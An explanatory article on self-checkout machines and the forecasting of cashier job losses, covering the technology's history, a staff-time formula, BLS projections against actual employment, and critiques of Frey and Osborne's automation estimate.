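# What Self-Checkout Shows About Forecasting Job Loss from Automation

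## How self-checkout works and what a job-loss forecast has to get right

Self-checkout is a till at which customers scan and pay for goods themselves instead of going to a cashier. One employee usually watches several machines. Supermarkets are the main users, but some department stores, convenience stores and libraries have it too. The first machine went into a supermarket in 1986. Forecasters have long expected self-checkout to eliminate cashiers, but shops still employ a great many of them. The case helps show how far to trust forecasts of job loss from automation, because the technology is old enough for people to count what happened to the jobs.

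Such a forecast depends on what the machine does and on what it leaves for the staff, so the mechanics matter.

### One purchase, step by step

A shopper passes the barcode on a tin of tomatoes over a scanner. The computer looks up the product's price and expected weight in the store's list. The shopper then puts the tin into a bag that rests on a scale in the bagging area. If the weight on the scale increases by about the expected amount, the shopper can go on to the next item.

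This weight check lets a store leave customers alone with the goods, because it ties the item scanned to the item bagged. The Montreal inventor Howard Schneider described the whole sequence in his US patent, *Automated point-of-sale machine* (1992), in a form most shoppers today would recognise. When the weight does not match, the machine prompts the customer by voice or on screen and usually sends the same prompt to a terminal where an employee supervises several machines. The employee can talk to the customer over an intercom and key in a correction.

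A mismatch may mean theft, but it may also mean that the shopper has leaned on the scale or that the weight on file is out of date. The machine can't distinguish these causes, so a person has to check.

Loose fruit and vegetables have no barcode, so the shopper weighs them and picks the variety from a menu. Schneider expected this to be too hard for newcomers, and gave the machine a "beginner" setting in which the customer bags the item and the employee identifies it from a camera image. An employee must also check the customer's age for alcohol, knives and some medicines, and may have to remove a security tag.

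Customers pay at the end, by card or cash. In Schneider's design, the bag has to stay on the scale until the payment goes through, because lifting it early changes the weight and sets off a warning. The employee then glances at a picture of the floor, the trolley and the scanner surface, and presses a key to let the customer go. Schneider estimated that the glance takes about a second.

Self-checkout still needs attendant time, the staff time spent helping customers, checking ages, correcting errors and watching for theft. Retailers have tried to have each attendant cover more machines. Supermarket News' *Kroger to Test Software for Self-Checkout* reports that the Louisville division of the supermarket chain Kroger was trying a split screen that let one operator follow the running receipts of four machines at once.

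### Scan-and-go and checkout-free stores

Besides the fixed machine, there are two other kinds of self-checkout. In one, called scan-and-go, customers scan items with a handheld device or phone as they pick them up, then pay at a kiosk or in an app. There is no bagging scale, so stores spot-check some baskets. Fortune (2023) interviewed a shopper with a progressive neurodegenerative disease who uses a walker and likes Stop & Shop because scan-and-go makes the trip easier. Retailers have tended to present scan-and-go as an addition to other checkouts. In the Associated Press's *Kroger eyes a new kind of high-tech shopping experience* (2019), a manager at a Kroger store in Gainesville, Georgia, called it "just another option".

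A checkout-free store uses cameras and sensors to track what customers take. The German broadcaster DW's *Our love-hate relationship with self-checkouts* (2022) describes how customers at Amazon's shops scan a code from an app at the entrance, take items or put them back, and leave without scanning anything they buy. Amazon then bills their card. People still work in these stores. According to the payments-news site PYMNTS's *Amazon’s Cashier-Less Store Evolved From Self-Checkout Machines*, staff at the first Amazon Go store checked IDs for alcohol, cooked in the kitchen and spent most of their time restocking shelves. Amazon also had workers in India labelling video to match purchases to the right shopper, so some of the attendant time had only moved elsewhere.

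### Humble's machine and the Kroger trial

David Humble, the president of a Florida electronics firm, had the idea at a grocery checkout in the early 1980s. According to PYMNTS, a customer lost patience with a slow cashier and scanned an item himself, and Humble then built a prototype from a personal computer, an industrial computer and a video screen. After three years of trials and $5 million of investment, according to DW, the first machines went into a Kroger store in the Atlanta area in 1986. Humble's company was called CheckRobot.

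The machine looked quite different from today's. *Self-service distribution system*, a patent that Humble and two colleagues applied for in 1984, describes a system in which the customer scans an item and sets it on a conveyor with a scale underneath. The conveyor carries the item into a tunnel, out of reach, past light beams that detect a hand following it in. If the weight is wrong, the belt reverses and returns the item. Otherwise the item continues to the far end for bagging. Schoenburg (1990), reporting from a trade convention for the Associated Press, wrote that the later version asked customers in a gentle electronic voice to set the last item aside.

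Staff were part of this design from the start. The machine did not take payment. One cashier served two or more lanes, taking payments, entering coupons, and ringing up items that were too large for the tunnel or had no barcode. Each lane had a lamp that customers could use to call for help.

In *System for security processing of retailed articles*, Humble, Gentzler and Tilidetzke (1988) proposed further checks against fraud, such as measuring the item's shape and reading its barcode a second time inside the tunnel. Schneider pointed out that customers could cheat more simply by skipping the scanner and putting goods straight into the bags. His own machine had the scale under the bag, the arrangement most shops ended up with. Progressive Grocer's *Grocery Tech* credits Schneider with the first self-checkout, installed at a Price Chopper supermarket in New York in 1992. Kroger's trial was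 six years earlier, so Humble has the better claim to being first, although the modern machine owes more to Schneider's layout.

After an 11-year-old demonstrated the machine at a 1987 convention, Humble also made a forecast, telling a reporter that it would "sweep all of retail". *Ringing It Up*, a 1989 Los Angeles Times article, reported that a Kroger in Morrow, Georgia, had the system in two of its eight lanes. The programme was nearly three years old, but a company spokesman said there were no plans to take it to other stores, citing the expense and a costly corporate overhaul. According to PYMNTS, the machines cost about twice as much as ordinary checkouts. In 2003 Humble said, "I thought it would have taken off faster than it did."

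The best-known comment on the trial came from Donald F. Dufek, then a group vice president at Kroger. He said that "it takes the consumer longer to do her own checkout", but that she perceives it as faster because she is the one doing it. The Oklahoman, an Oklahoma City newspaper, published the remark in Sharon Dowell's article on self-checkout on 20 May 1987. It is now mostly quoted second-hand, in pieces such as *'It Sucks, And I Hate It'*, which credits the newspaper. One executive's impression of one trial is weak evidence by itself, but later research supports it. A University of Illinois study found that transactions with a cashier were on average 100 seconds shorter, and Taylor, one of the researchers, gave nearly the same explanation as Dufek for why self-checkout can still feel quicker.

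Self-checkout moves the scanning from cashiers to customers, who are slower at it and unpaid, so it does not make checking out faster. Whether it saves the store any staff, and how many, can be calculated.

### The staff-time identity

For any store, or for a whole country's stores, the staff time that checkout takes is

Staff time = V × [(1 − s) × c + s × a]

V is the volume of goods sold, counted in items. The self-checkout share, s, is the fraction of those items that goes through self-checkout, so 1 − s is the fraction that goes through staffed checkouts. The letter c is the staff time per item at a staffed checkout, and a is the attendant time per item at self-checkout.

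The formula is true by definition, because every item goes through either a staffed till or a self-checkout, and total staff time is the sum of the time spent at each. People can disagree only about the four numbers, and each is harder to estimate than it looks.

In the formula, s is the share of goods that go through self-checkout, but retailers often report the share of transactions. If people with a few items use the machines and people with full trolleys queue for a cashier, the share of transactions is larger, and a forecaster who uses it for s will overstate the saving.

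The time c includes waiting, because a cashier with no customer is still on the clock. Stores cannot always predict how many cashiers they will need. A Kroger manager in Mississippi gave this as the reason for four new machines in 2001, in the Vicksburg Post's *Registers allow customers to check own groceries*. A store pays no wages for an idle machine, so self-checkout may save some waiting as well as some scanning. But c can also rise as the machines spread. The Illinois study found that people would rather take fresh produce, flowers and bulky bags of dog food to a cashier. If those goods stay at the staffed tills, the average item there probably takes longer than it used to.

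The attendant time a depends on how many machines one person can watch and how much passes through each. Suppose an attendant watches n machines, and each handles q items an hour, idle spells included. The attendant's hour then covers n × q items, so a = 1/(n × q). A cashier who handles Q items an hour gives c = 1/Q. Dividing one by the other,

a/c = Q / (n × q)

If shoppers were as fast as cashiers, having one attendant for every four machines would cut staff time per item to a quarter. Shoppers are slower, so the cut is smaller, and Dufek's remark matters to the payroll as well as to the customer. The store does not pay for the shopper's extra minutes, but they reduce the number of items checked out per hour of the attendant's paid time.

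The number of lanes one cashier can handle, n, has fallen short of promises before. CheckRobot said that one cashier could handle three to eight lanes. A 1990 newspaper article by Eben Shapiro, which Schneider quotes in his patent, reported one cashier for every two lanes, with other employees nearby to help confused customers, and concluded that the promised labour savings had not come. Schneider was promoting a rival design and had good reason to pick an unflattering passage, but the gap is still wide. Customers' confusion caused it, and an engineer would not have seen that by testing the scanner.

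The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2026) explains that automation is supposed to let people operate a machine without the relevant expertise, because the machine has it, but that this changes where a human must stand by as a fail-safe. The article also names self-checkout lines as automation that does not perform better than people. A supermarket attendant is a modest fail-safe, and *a* accounts for keeping one.

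Without any machines, a store would need V × c of staff time. Dividing the formula by that leaves 1 − s × (1 − a/c), so, for a given volume of sales, the fraction of checkout time saved is

s × (1 − a/c)

Because the two factors are multiplied, the savings are small if either factor is low. A machine that needs no attendant saves little labor if few customers use it, and a popular machine saves little if it needs constant help from staff.

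### From a task to a job

A common forecast is that the cashier's job will disappear because a machine can do the task. This amounts to setting s to 1 in the formula, so that every item in every shop goes through a machine, although some shops never buy one and some customers refuse to use it. It also means setting a to 0, so that nobody checks ages, clears weight errors or watches the door. The bracket becomes (0 × c) + (1 × 0), and staff time is zero.

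V has dropped out of the sum because staff spend no time on any item, however many people buy. This may be why forecasters so rarely mention it. But V matters again as soon as s falls below 1 or a rises above 0. A forecast that half the jobs will go because half the task can be automated assumes that sales stay the same. Sales may change because the population grows, shops open for longer, or customers move to ordering online, where the goods pass through neither kind of till.

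The best-known number of this sort is Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne's 2013 estimate of a 97 percent probability that computers could take over the cashier's job. It concerns what computers can do. Economists use "exposure" to mean a measure of how much of a job's work a technology could do. Exposure carries no information about s, a or V.

Whether automating a task eliminates a job depends on many decisions, and the people who make them have their own reasons. Jim Mills, who ran an IGA supermarket in Edmond, Oklahoma, bought two machines around 2000 because he wanted to be the first in the state to have them. He told the Christian Science Monitor (*Call it the real express lane*) that he thought they would make his store unique "from a marketing standpoint". CheckRobot's vice president of marketing offered the machines to grocers in 1990 as an answer to a shortage of young workers.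 The spokesman for the food workers' union doubted that customers would find it convenient to do the store's work.

Losses from goods that leave without payment also matter, though the formula has no term for them because it counts time, not money. They can lead a retailer to close machines, which lowers s, or to post more staff beside the machines, which raises a. Lawmakers can also require either change.

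Saving staff time also doesn't always reduce jobs. A store that needs fewer hours at the tills can dismiss people, leave vacancies unfilled, shorten the queues, or give the hours to another department. *Self-Scan Checkouts Register With Grocers* (Los Angeles Times, 2003) reports that Albertsons and other chains said they were moving clerks to the bakery, deli, floral and meat counters. The Vicksburg manager said that the machines had not meant fewer employees at other Kroger stores and probably would not there. Companies have an obvious interest in saying so while they install the machines, and only payroll records could settle whether it was true. If they were right, each clerk who moved from the till to the deli counter would change occupation in the official statistics, reducing the count of cashiers by one without changing the number of people the store employed.

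## Forecasts of cashier jobs compared with actual employment

Nobody can check a forecast of job loss unless it gives a number and a date. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has published such figures for cashiers for decades. Each round gives the number of people in an occupation in a base year and a figure for ten or twelve years later. BLS calls these later figures projections, meaning what would happen if its assumptions held. It later compares them with actual employment.

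### The 1988 projection

In 1988 the United States had 2,310,000 cashiers. BLS projected 2,614,000 for the year 2000, a rise of 13.2 percent, compared with 15.3 percent for jobs of all kinds. Its economists were considering bar code readers rather than self-checkout, which hardly any store had at the time. They expected more stores to install the readers, so that each cashier could serve more customers. In the staff-time formula, this means they expected c, the staff time per item at a staffed checkout, to fall.

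The number of cashiers grew by 42.4 percent, to 3,289,000 in 2000. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *When the future becomes the past* (2003), cashiers gained 979,000 jobs over the period, more than any other occupation and more than three times the projected 304,000.

Alpert and Auyer (2003), in *Evaluating the BLS 1988–2000 employment projections*, put the error at 20.5 percent. They divide the miss by the actual figure:

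(3,289,000 − 2,614,000) ÷ 3,289,000 = 0.205

That is a poor result for so large an occupation, since the average error in the same round was 14.8 percent among occupations with more than 600,000 workers. Still, BLS had the direction right, and relying on Humble's 1987 forecast for his machine would have given a much worse prediction.

### Which assumption was wrong

BLS builds its figure for an occupation from two ingredients. One is the number of jobs in each industry. The other is the industry's staffing pattern, the share of its workers in each occupation. For cashiers the calculation is

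cashiers = sum over all industries of (jobs in the industry × cashiers' share of those jobs)

If an industry has a million workers and 30 percent of them are cashiers, it contributes 300,000 cashier jobs to the total. An analyst who expects a machine to replace cashiers lowers the percentage, while one who expects people to shop less lowers the number of workers.

Because BLS projects industry sizes and staffing patterns separately, analysts can check afterwards which one was wrong. Alpert and Auyer reran the projection twice, first with the projected staffing patterns and the actual size of every industry in 2000, then with the projected industry sizes and the actual staffing patterns.

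| Industry sizes | Staffing patterns | Error for cashiers in 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Projected | Projected | 20.5% |
| Actual | Projected | 20.5% |
| Projected | Actual | 0.2% |

BLS's error came almost entirely from misjudging how many cashiers stores would use, rather than how much the industries that employ them would grow. If BLS had known in 1988 exactly how many people would work in every industry twelve years later, its cashier forecast would have been just as far off, but if it had known what share of those workers would be cashiers, the forecast would have been within about 7,000 of the actual number.

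The test locates the error without explaining it. The cashiers' share of shop workers could have turned out high because bar code readers saved less time than BLS expected. It could also have turned out high because stores cut other staff. Alpert and Auyer's table has a clue in the row for retail salespersons, the staff who help customers choose. BLS projected 4,564,000 of them for 2000 and there were 4,223,000, about 340,000 too few. (The article's text treats the 340,000 as growth and concludes that BLS had overestimated the effect of discount stores on sales staff. The table shows the opposite.)

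The error nearly disappears when the two occupations are combined. BLS projected 7,178,000 cashiers and salespersons, 4.4 percent below the actual 7,512,000. One plausible explanation is that stores moved towards a format in which customers find the goods themselves and carry them to a till, which takes fewer salespeople and more cashiers. If so, this earlier transfer of work to customers created cashier jobs, because somebody still had to take the money. The figures can't confirm this, and some of the shift from salespeople to cashiers may only reflect what employers called their staff.

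### How Frey and Osborne reached 97 percent

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) gives cashiers a 97 percent probability of being automatable, which is a different kind of number from an employment forecast. It scores 702 US occupations this way and ranks only 45 as more automatable than cashiers.

They worked in three steps, using data from O*NET, which describes the tasks of each occupation and rates the abilities it requires. The US Department of Labor sponsors the database.

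First, they and a group of machine-learning researchers labelled 70 occupations by hand, drawing on a workshop at Oxford University. They read the O*NET description of each job and asked whether computer-controlled equipment could perform its tasks, given enough data. They gave an occupation a 1 if they judged every task automatable, and a 0 otherwise. They chose the 70 occupations they felt surest about.

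Second, they picked nine O*NET ratings to represent work that is hard to automate. Three concern perception and handling (finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and work in cramped spaces), two concern creativity (originality and knowledge of the fine arts), and four concern social skills (perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and caring for others).

Third, they trained a statistical classifier to guess the label from the nine ratings. The classifier gives each occupation a score, f, and turns it into a probability:

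P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−f))

A score of zero corresponds to a probability of 0.5, and a score of about 3.5 to 0.97. To test the classifier, Frey and Osborne trained it on half of the labelled occupations and had it predict the labels of the other half, repeating this 100 times with different halves. They measured accuracy as the probability that the classifier would score a randomly chosen "automatable" job above a randomly chosen "not automatable" one. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect classifier 1; theirs reached 0.894. They then ran it on all 702 occupations, including the 70 they had labelled.

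Cashiers were one of the 70 occupations that a group of researchers labelled by hand before any statistical analysis. The paper's appendix gives cashiers a label of 1, which means the researchers judged that computers could do the whole job. The 97 percent figure largely reflects that judgement, because the formula that produced it was fitted to those labels.

Cashiers would probably have scored high even without their label, since counter and rental clerks, whom nobody labelled, also came out at 97 percent. The classifier did not simply return its inputs. *Understanding job loss predictions from artificial intelligence*, a critique from the American Action Forum, a US think tank, points out that the model gave restaurant servers a 94 percent probability of automation, although the researchers had labelled them as not automatable. It gave surveyors 38 percent, although they had been labelled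 as automatable. Frey and Osborne treat such changes as the model correcting noisy labels, but the servers' result is a reason to doubt the cashiers' score. None of the nine ratings measures whether customers want to be served by a person, or whether they will pay if nobody is watching.

A label of 1 also describes something different from self-checkout. It means that machines could do all of an occupation's tasks, perhaps after someone had simplified them, but at self-checkout the customer does the main task. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' handbook entry *Cashiers* lists other duties too, including handling returns and exchanges, answering questions about store policy, checking ages, fetching online orders for collection, and mopping. In 2013 it was safe to assume that machines could do the scanning, but much less obvious that they could do the rest.

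Frey and Osborne's forecast covers "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They add that one can judge whether a job was truly automatable only once a computer has taken it over, at some indeterminate point in the future. By that definition, the number of cashiers still working can never count as evidence against their 97 percent estimate.

Frey and Osborne wrote, "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated," and listed what they had left out: wages and the price of machines, regulation and political resistance, the difficulty of predicting technology, and the possibility that automating some tasks frees workers for others. Most of these directly affect the four numbers in the staff-time formula. Yet they also wrote that the probabilities can serve as a rough timeline, with computers likely to replace workers in high-probability jobs "relatively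 soon". That made it easier to mistake the 97 percent figure for a forecast.

### The critics

Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, examined the method step by step. Several of their objections concern the estimate that 47 percent of US jobs were at high risk. That estimate depends on counting every occupation with an automation probability above 0.7. The share would be 31 percent with a threshold of 0.9 and 64 percent with a threshold of 0.5. Cashiers, at 0.97, are above all three thresholds, so this objection doesn't change their classification as high risk.

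Coelli and Borland argue that the people who labelled jobs as automatable or not knew too little about those jobs. Accountants, for example, were labelled fully automatable, although much of their work consists of interpreting records and interviewing staff. Coelli and Borland also suspect that technology experts tend to expect technology to have large effects.

A more technical objection is that the forecasts conflict with Frey and Osborne's own account of dexterity. They call it a bottleneck, so jobs that need more of it should be rated harder to automate. But Coelli and Borland compared the published probabilities with the O*NET ratings and found that occupations with higher ratings for finger and manual dexterity had higher probabilities of automation. Cashiers handle eggs, loose onions and awkward bags all day, so under this theory their job should be hard to automate, yet the forecast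 rates it as easy.

Coelli and Borland also doubt the timeline in Frey and Osborne's forecast. The probabilities cluster near 0 and 1, and Frey and Osborne interpret the gap in the middle as a pause between two waves of automation. Coelli and Borland think the clustering comes from the formula and from labels that were split almost evenly (37 of the 70 occupations got a 1). If they are right, a probability of 0.97 does not mean cashier jobs will be automated sooner than an occupation at 0.8.

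They then compared the probabilities with employment in 701 occupations from 2013 to 2018. They tested whether high-risk jobs had done worse than others, not whether they had vanished, since Frey and Osborne had not predicted that. High-risk jobs had done slightly worse. A probability of 1 rather than 0 was associated with 6.6 percentage points less growth over the five years. But the probabilities accounted for only 2.4 percent of the variation in growth between occupations, and high-risk occupations still grew by about 7.4 percent. For an occupation with the cashier's score, the fitted line gives growth of roughly 6.6 percent.

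The link shrank and was no longer statistically significant when the analysis included an older, simpler classification, which sorts jobs by whether they are routine and whether they are manual. Routine office and sales jobs, which include cashiers, grew by about 1 percent, while the other groups grew by 11 or 12 percent. So in these years, knowing that cashiering is routine would have been more useful than knowing its score of 0.97. However, the test covered only five years, a period of strong hiring, and the claim was about a decade or two.

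Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn raised a different objection. People with the same job title do different things, so a machine may threaten one cashier's job and not another's. Using a survey in which workers reported their own tasks, they estimated the risk for each worker and concluded that only 9 percent of US jobs were at risk. Their argument applies well to cashiers, who work in places as different as supermarkets and petrol stations, but their estimate is less convincing. Coelli and Borland found that the gap between 47 and 9 percent comes mainly from the survey, which sorts workers into only 39 broad occupational groups and so blurs the differences between occupations. The gap is therefore little evidence of how much cashiers' jobs vary.

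Frey and Osborne published their paper in a journal in 2017 and kept both the disclaimer about actual job losses and the sentence about a rough timeline. In a 2018 note for the Oxford Martin School, the research institute where they had done the work, they replied that people had misread their estimates as a prediction of mass unemployment. Their reply is a fair account of what they had meant, but it also concedes that a retailer, a union or a minister cannot use the 97 percent figure to predict how many cashiers there will be in any particular year.

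In 2017 the investment firm Cornerstone Capital Group estimated that automation put 6 million to 7.5 million of about 16 million US retail jobs at risk over ten years, with cashiers among the most exposed. Most of that period has passed without losses on that scale. Rieley and Colato (2026), in *Industry and occupational employment projections overview and highlights, 2024–34*, put retail trade at 15.5 million jobs in 2024. This does not prove Cornerstone's estimate wrong, because a job can be at risk for ten years without being lost.

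### BLS projects a decline

In its recent rounds BLS has projected that the number of cashiers will fall. The table sets the last three beside the 1988 round.

| Period | Projected change in cashier jobs | Percent | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988–2000 | +304,000 | +13.2 | +25,300 |
| 2023–33 | −353,100 | about −11 | −35,300 |
| 2024–34 | −313,600 | −9.9 | −31,400 |
| 2025–35 | −200,600 | −6.5 | −20,100 |

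In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' latest projections, cashiers rank first in *Occupations with the largest job declines*, ahead of office clerks. This is partly because there are so many cashiers. Data entry keyers are projected to lose 25.5 percent of their jobs, but that is only 33,600 jobs.

The projected loss has shrunk in each of the last two rounds, and by more than a third in the latest. In the 2024–34 round, BLS projected that the number of cashiers would fall from 3,157,200 to 2,843,600. In the next round, it projected a fall from 3,106,300 to 2,905,700 by 2035, 62,100 more cashiers than it had projected for 2034.

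BLS economists Rieley and Colato call self-checkout the main factor holding down demand for cashiers in the 2024–34 projections. The handbook also cites online shopping. But both components of the projection can lower the cashier count, and some of the decline is unrelated to checkouts.

Petrol stations best show how cashier jobs can be lost to a technology that does not automate cashiers' work. They employ about 600,000 cashiers, which is 19 percent of all cashiers and roughly 61 percent of the industry's 983,400 workers. BLS projected that the industry would lose 138,200 jobs by 2034, mainly because electric cars do not need petrol. If cashiers keep their share of the remaining jobs, about 84,000 of the lost jobs would be cashier jobs, more than a quarter of the projected loss for cashiers in all industries.

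Grocery and specialty food shops, by contrast, were projected to shrink by only 1 percent, and general merchandise stores to grow. Most of the remaining loss must therefore come from a fall in cashiers' share of shop workers. BLS got this share wrong in its 1988 round of projections, when it also expected a checkout machine, the bar code reader, to hold it down. The share is therefore where the current projection is most likely to fail, although the earlier error doesn't prove that BLS is wrong again. Customers do the work at a self-checkout, which was not true of the bar code reader, and the number of cashiers has been falling lately.

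The smaller projected loss of cashier jobs probably has a good deal to do with the forecast for retail trade as a whole. The 2024–34 round projected that retail would lose 181,900 jobs, and the next round, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026), projected a loss of 27,500. The cashier figure could therefore have improved by 113,000 without any change in analysts' opinions of self-checkout.

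BLS projections are also deliberately cautious. BLS assumes that technology will change jobs at about the pace it has in the past, and it adjusts a staffing pattern for a new technology only when it finds the evidence convincing. Rieley and Colato note that displacement has typically taken "longer than technologists expect". This approach keeps BLS from relying on enthusiasts' forecasts, such as Humble's, but it would also delay BLS in projecting the effects of a machine that did spread quickly. The agency acknowledges that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advances much faster than before. It advises readers to rely more on the direction and relative size of a change than on the exact number.

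Stores could cut the projected 200,000 or 300,000 cashier jobs without layoffs by leaving some vacancies unfilled. In the 2024–34 round, BLS projected an average loss of 31,400 cashier jobs a year. It also expected about 542,600 openings a year, all to replace people who move to other work or leave the labour force. That is about 17 openings for every job lost. The people most affected would be those who would otherwise have been hired.

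### The count since 1988

BLS counts cashiers in two ways. Its yearly wage survey collects employers' counts of their workers in each occupation. Its projections programme starts from that survey and adds self-employed workers, though probably few cashiers are self-employed. The wage survey's count of cashiers peaked at about 3.6 million in 2018 and 2019, then fell to about 3.3 million in 2020. The other figures in the table come from the projections programme, and the table also shows cashiers as a share of all US jobs.

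| Year | Cashiers | Share of all jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 2,310,000 | 1.96% |
| 2000 | 3,289,000 | 2.29% |
| 2019 | about 3.6 million | about 2.2% |
| 2024 | 3,157,200 | 1.86% |
| 2025 | 3,106,300 | 1.82% |
| 2035 (projected) | 2,905,700 | 1.65% |

The number of cashiers rose, with some interruptions, for more than thirty years after the first self-checkout machine went into a Kroger store. Since 2019 it has fallen by about half a million, or one in seven. People who argue about self-checkout tend to cite only one of these trends.

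There were about 800,000 more cashiers in 2025 than in 1988, but they made up a smaller share of all jobs. If cashiers had kept their 2000 share, there would have been about 3.9 million in 2025, nearly 800,000 more than there were. The occupation has therefore fallen behind the rest of the workforce by much more than the raw count suggests. Machines may not explain the whole gap, because cashiers' share also falls when hospitals and software companies hire more people. BLS has also revised its occupational definitions several times since 1988, so small differences over the long run mean little.

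### What the fall since 2019 can be blamed on

**Online sales** are the easiest cause to estimate. Rieley and Colato report that the online share of US retail sales rose from 10.6 percent in 2019 to 16.1 percent in 2024. The in-store share therefore fell from 89.4 to 83.9 percent, a drop of about 6 percent. If cashier jobs had fallen in proportion, about 220,000 would have been lost, a little under half of the actual fall. The true effect is probably smaller, because total sales grew over the same years and many cashiers work in places such as petrol stations and restaurants, where the online figures hardly apply. In the staff-time formula, the shift to online sales is a change in V, the volume of goods that passes through the tills, and it would have happened without self-checkout.

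The pandemic explains why cashier employment dropped so suddenly in 2020, when total US employment fell from 162.8 million to 153.5 million, according to the yearly series from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. It is a poor explanation for cashier employment in 2025, because total employment had passed its 2019 level by 2022 and reached 170 million in 2024, while cashier employment never recovered. The pandemic may have sped up other changes, such as the shift to online shopping. The online share of sales jumped to 14.5 percent in 2020, slipped back, and later passed that level.

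Wages suggest that machines alone don't explain the fall in cashier jobs. The median cashier earned $31,190 a year in 2024 and $32,880 in 2025, a rise of 5.4 percent, while the median for all workers rose by 3 percent. If stores had simply stopped wanting cashiers, one would expect cashiers' pay to lag. Falling numbers with rising pay look more like a shortage, in which cashiers leave for better jobs and stores raise pay to keep the rest. But minimum wage laws would produce the same pattern, as would stores cutting their lowest-paid jobs first. Higher pay also makes machines a better purchase, so wages can be a cause of automation as well as a rival explanation for the job losses. One year of figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

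Whether a cashier whose work changes is still counted as a cashier depends on the new tasks. The BLS handbook counts overseeing self-checkout stands as cashier work, so an employee who moves from a staffed till to watching six machines remains a cashier in the statistics. But an employee who moves to picking online orders in the aisles becomes a stocker or order filler. BLS expected that occupation to gain 235,000 jobs between 2024 and 2034, three quarters as many as it expected cashiers to lose. Some of those jobs will be filled by former cashiers in the same shops. Because cashiers also fetch orders and stock shelves, employers must often decide which occupation a worker belongs in.

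Once these other factors are taken into account, self-checkout may explain a large or small part of the half million missing cashier jobs. The national count can't show how much, because the changes affecting it happened at the same time. The timing of changes in the count rules out only the claim that self-checkout had already reduced cashier employment by the 2010s.

### England's checkout assistants

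In a 2019 study of automation in England, the UK's Office for National Statistics reported that the number of supermarket checkout assistants fell by 25.3 percent between 2011 and 2017. The number of American cashiers was still growing during those years.

Part of the contrast may come from what each country counts. The British figure covers supermarket checkouts, where self-checkout is most common. The American figure covers all cashiers, only 29 percent of whom work in food and beverage shops. If American food shops had also cut a quarter of their cashiers and other employers had kept theirs, the national count would have fallen by about 7 percent, or some 230,000 jobs. A few good years for petrol stations and restaurants would have been enough to offset that loss. The effect of self-checkout on jobs is therefore more likely to show up in a count of supermarket staff than in a count of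 all cashiers.

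## How far self-checkout has spread and who uses it

Whether self-checkout could have eliminated any of these jobs depends first on how much shopping goes through it. Published figures for the 2020s range from about 30 percent to 55 percent, mostly because people use "adoption" for four different measures: the machines in use, the stores with at least one, the share of transactions made on them, and the share of sales.

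Measures of how far self-checkout has spread can differ widely, as they do in Germany. In August 2025 the EHI, a retail research institute in Cologne, counted 38,650 self-checkout machines in 10,366 stores, or one in 18 of the country's tills, according to Euro Security's *Every 18th checkout is a self-service checkout* (2025). Yet in a group of ten Edeka supermarkets in Hamburg, up to half of sales went through self-checkout, depending on the store, the trade magazine stores+shops (2025) reported. Logan's *50 percent more self-checkouts in Germany since 2023* (2025) mistakenly gives the country 71,000 tills instead of 710,000, which would make more than half of them self-checkouts.

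### What each percentage is a percentage of

The most quoted American figures come from an annual survey of food retailers by FMI, the trade association for the US food industry. Self-checkout took 18 percent of grocery transactions in 2018 and 30 percent in 2021, according to Young's *Self-Checkout, the Answer to Worker Shortage*. The share held steady in 2022, according to Baker (2024), an FMI vice president. The association's 2026 report puts it at one third, with about 60 percent of transactions at cashier lanes (Markenson 2026, *Stats and Facts from FMI's Signature Operations Benchmarking Report*). The remaining few percent may be online orders, which 80 percent of the surveyed retailers accept (FMI 2026). On these figures, self-checkout's share rose 12 points in three years and only about three in the next four.

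FMI's survey is also the source of a claim that self-checkout is nearly universal in American grocery stores. Baker writes that 96 percent of the retailers surveyed offered it, while Young writes that 96 percent of those retailers' 38,000 stores had it. A chain with machines in a tenth of its stores would count fully in Baker's figure but only for that tenth in Young's. Baker's version is probably right, because he works for FMI.

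Knowledge at Wharton, the Wharton business school's online magazine, reports that self-checkout accounted for 55 percent of grocery store transactions in 2022, far above FMI's figure of about 30 percent for the same year. The magazine attributes its figure to "one study" but names neither the study nor the stores it covered. Readers can't tell what the 55 percent is a percentage of, so a forecaster should leave it out.

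Older figures conflict too. RBR, a London research firm that publishes a yearly count of self-checkout machines, estimated around 2012 that at least a quarter of US supermarket transactions went through them, according to the trade site Retail Customer Experience. That is more than FMI found six years later. The two probably measured different groups of stores, though usage could have fallen in between. The same article says the machines made up two thirds of the tills in US supermarkets, which can't be right. Retail Customer Experience had earlier reported that North America had 84,000 machines at the end of 2009, or about two for each of the 38,000 stores in FMI's later survey. If those were two thirds of all tills, the typical supermarket would have had only three or four. RBR probably found that two thirds of supermarkets had some machines.

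The best recent figures come from a study of losses at self-checkout by Matt Hopkins, a criminologist at the University of Leicester, for the industry group ECR Retail Loss. It drew on data from 39 retailers with a combined turnover of €1 trillion. According to the University of Leicester (2026), 54 percent of store transactions now go through self-checkout, and stores' losses rose by 22 percent on average in the first year after they introduced it. The trade magazine Convenience Store specifies that the 54 percent covers only stores with self-checkout, at retailers that shared data. The figure is not the share for any country, because the retailers come from several, including the UK, the US, Germany, Turkey and Australia (The Grocer), and retailers that join a study of self-checkout losses are also likely to use the machines heavily.

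Self-checkout's share of sales in those stores was lower, at 41 percent, according to Neerman (2026), in *[Study] Self-checkout registers lead to significantly higher shrinkage*, because customers take smaller baskets to the machines.

| Figure | Year | What it is a percentage of |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 2018 | Grocery transactions at US retailers in FMI's survey |
| 30% | 2021 | The same |
| 55% | 2022 | Grocery transactions, in stores the source does not identify |
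| One third | 2026 report | Grocery transactions at US retailers in FMI's survey |
| 54% | 2026 report | Transactions in stores with self-checkout, 39 retailers in 11 countries |
| 41% | 2026 report | Sales in the same stores |

The last two rows give the relative size of the baskets. Dividing each kind of till's share of sales by its share of transactions,

(41 ÷ 54) ÷ (59 ÷ 46) = 0.59

The average purchase at self-checkout was worth about 59 percent of the average purchase at a staffed till. A forecaster who used self-checkout's share of purchases (54 percent) in the staff-time formula instead of its share of sales value (41 percent) would overstate the saving by about a third.

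If American baskets differ in the same proportion, FMI's one third of transactions shrinks to about a quarter of sales:

33 × 0.59 ÷ (33 × 0.59 + 60) = 0.245

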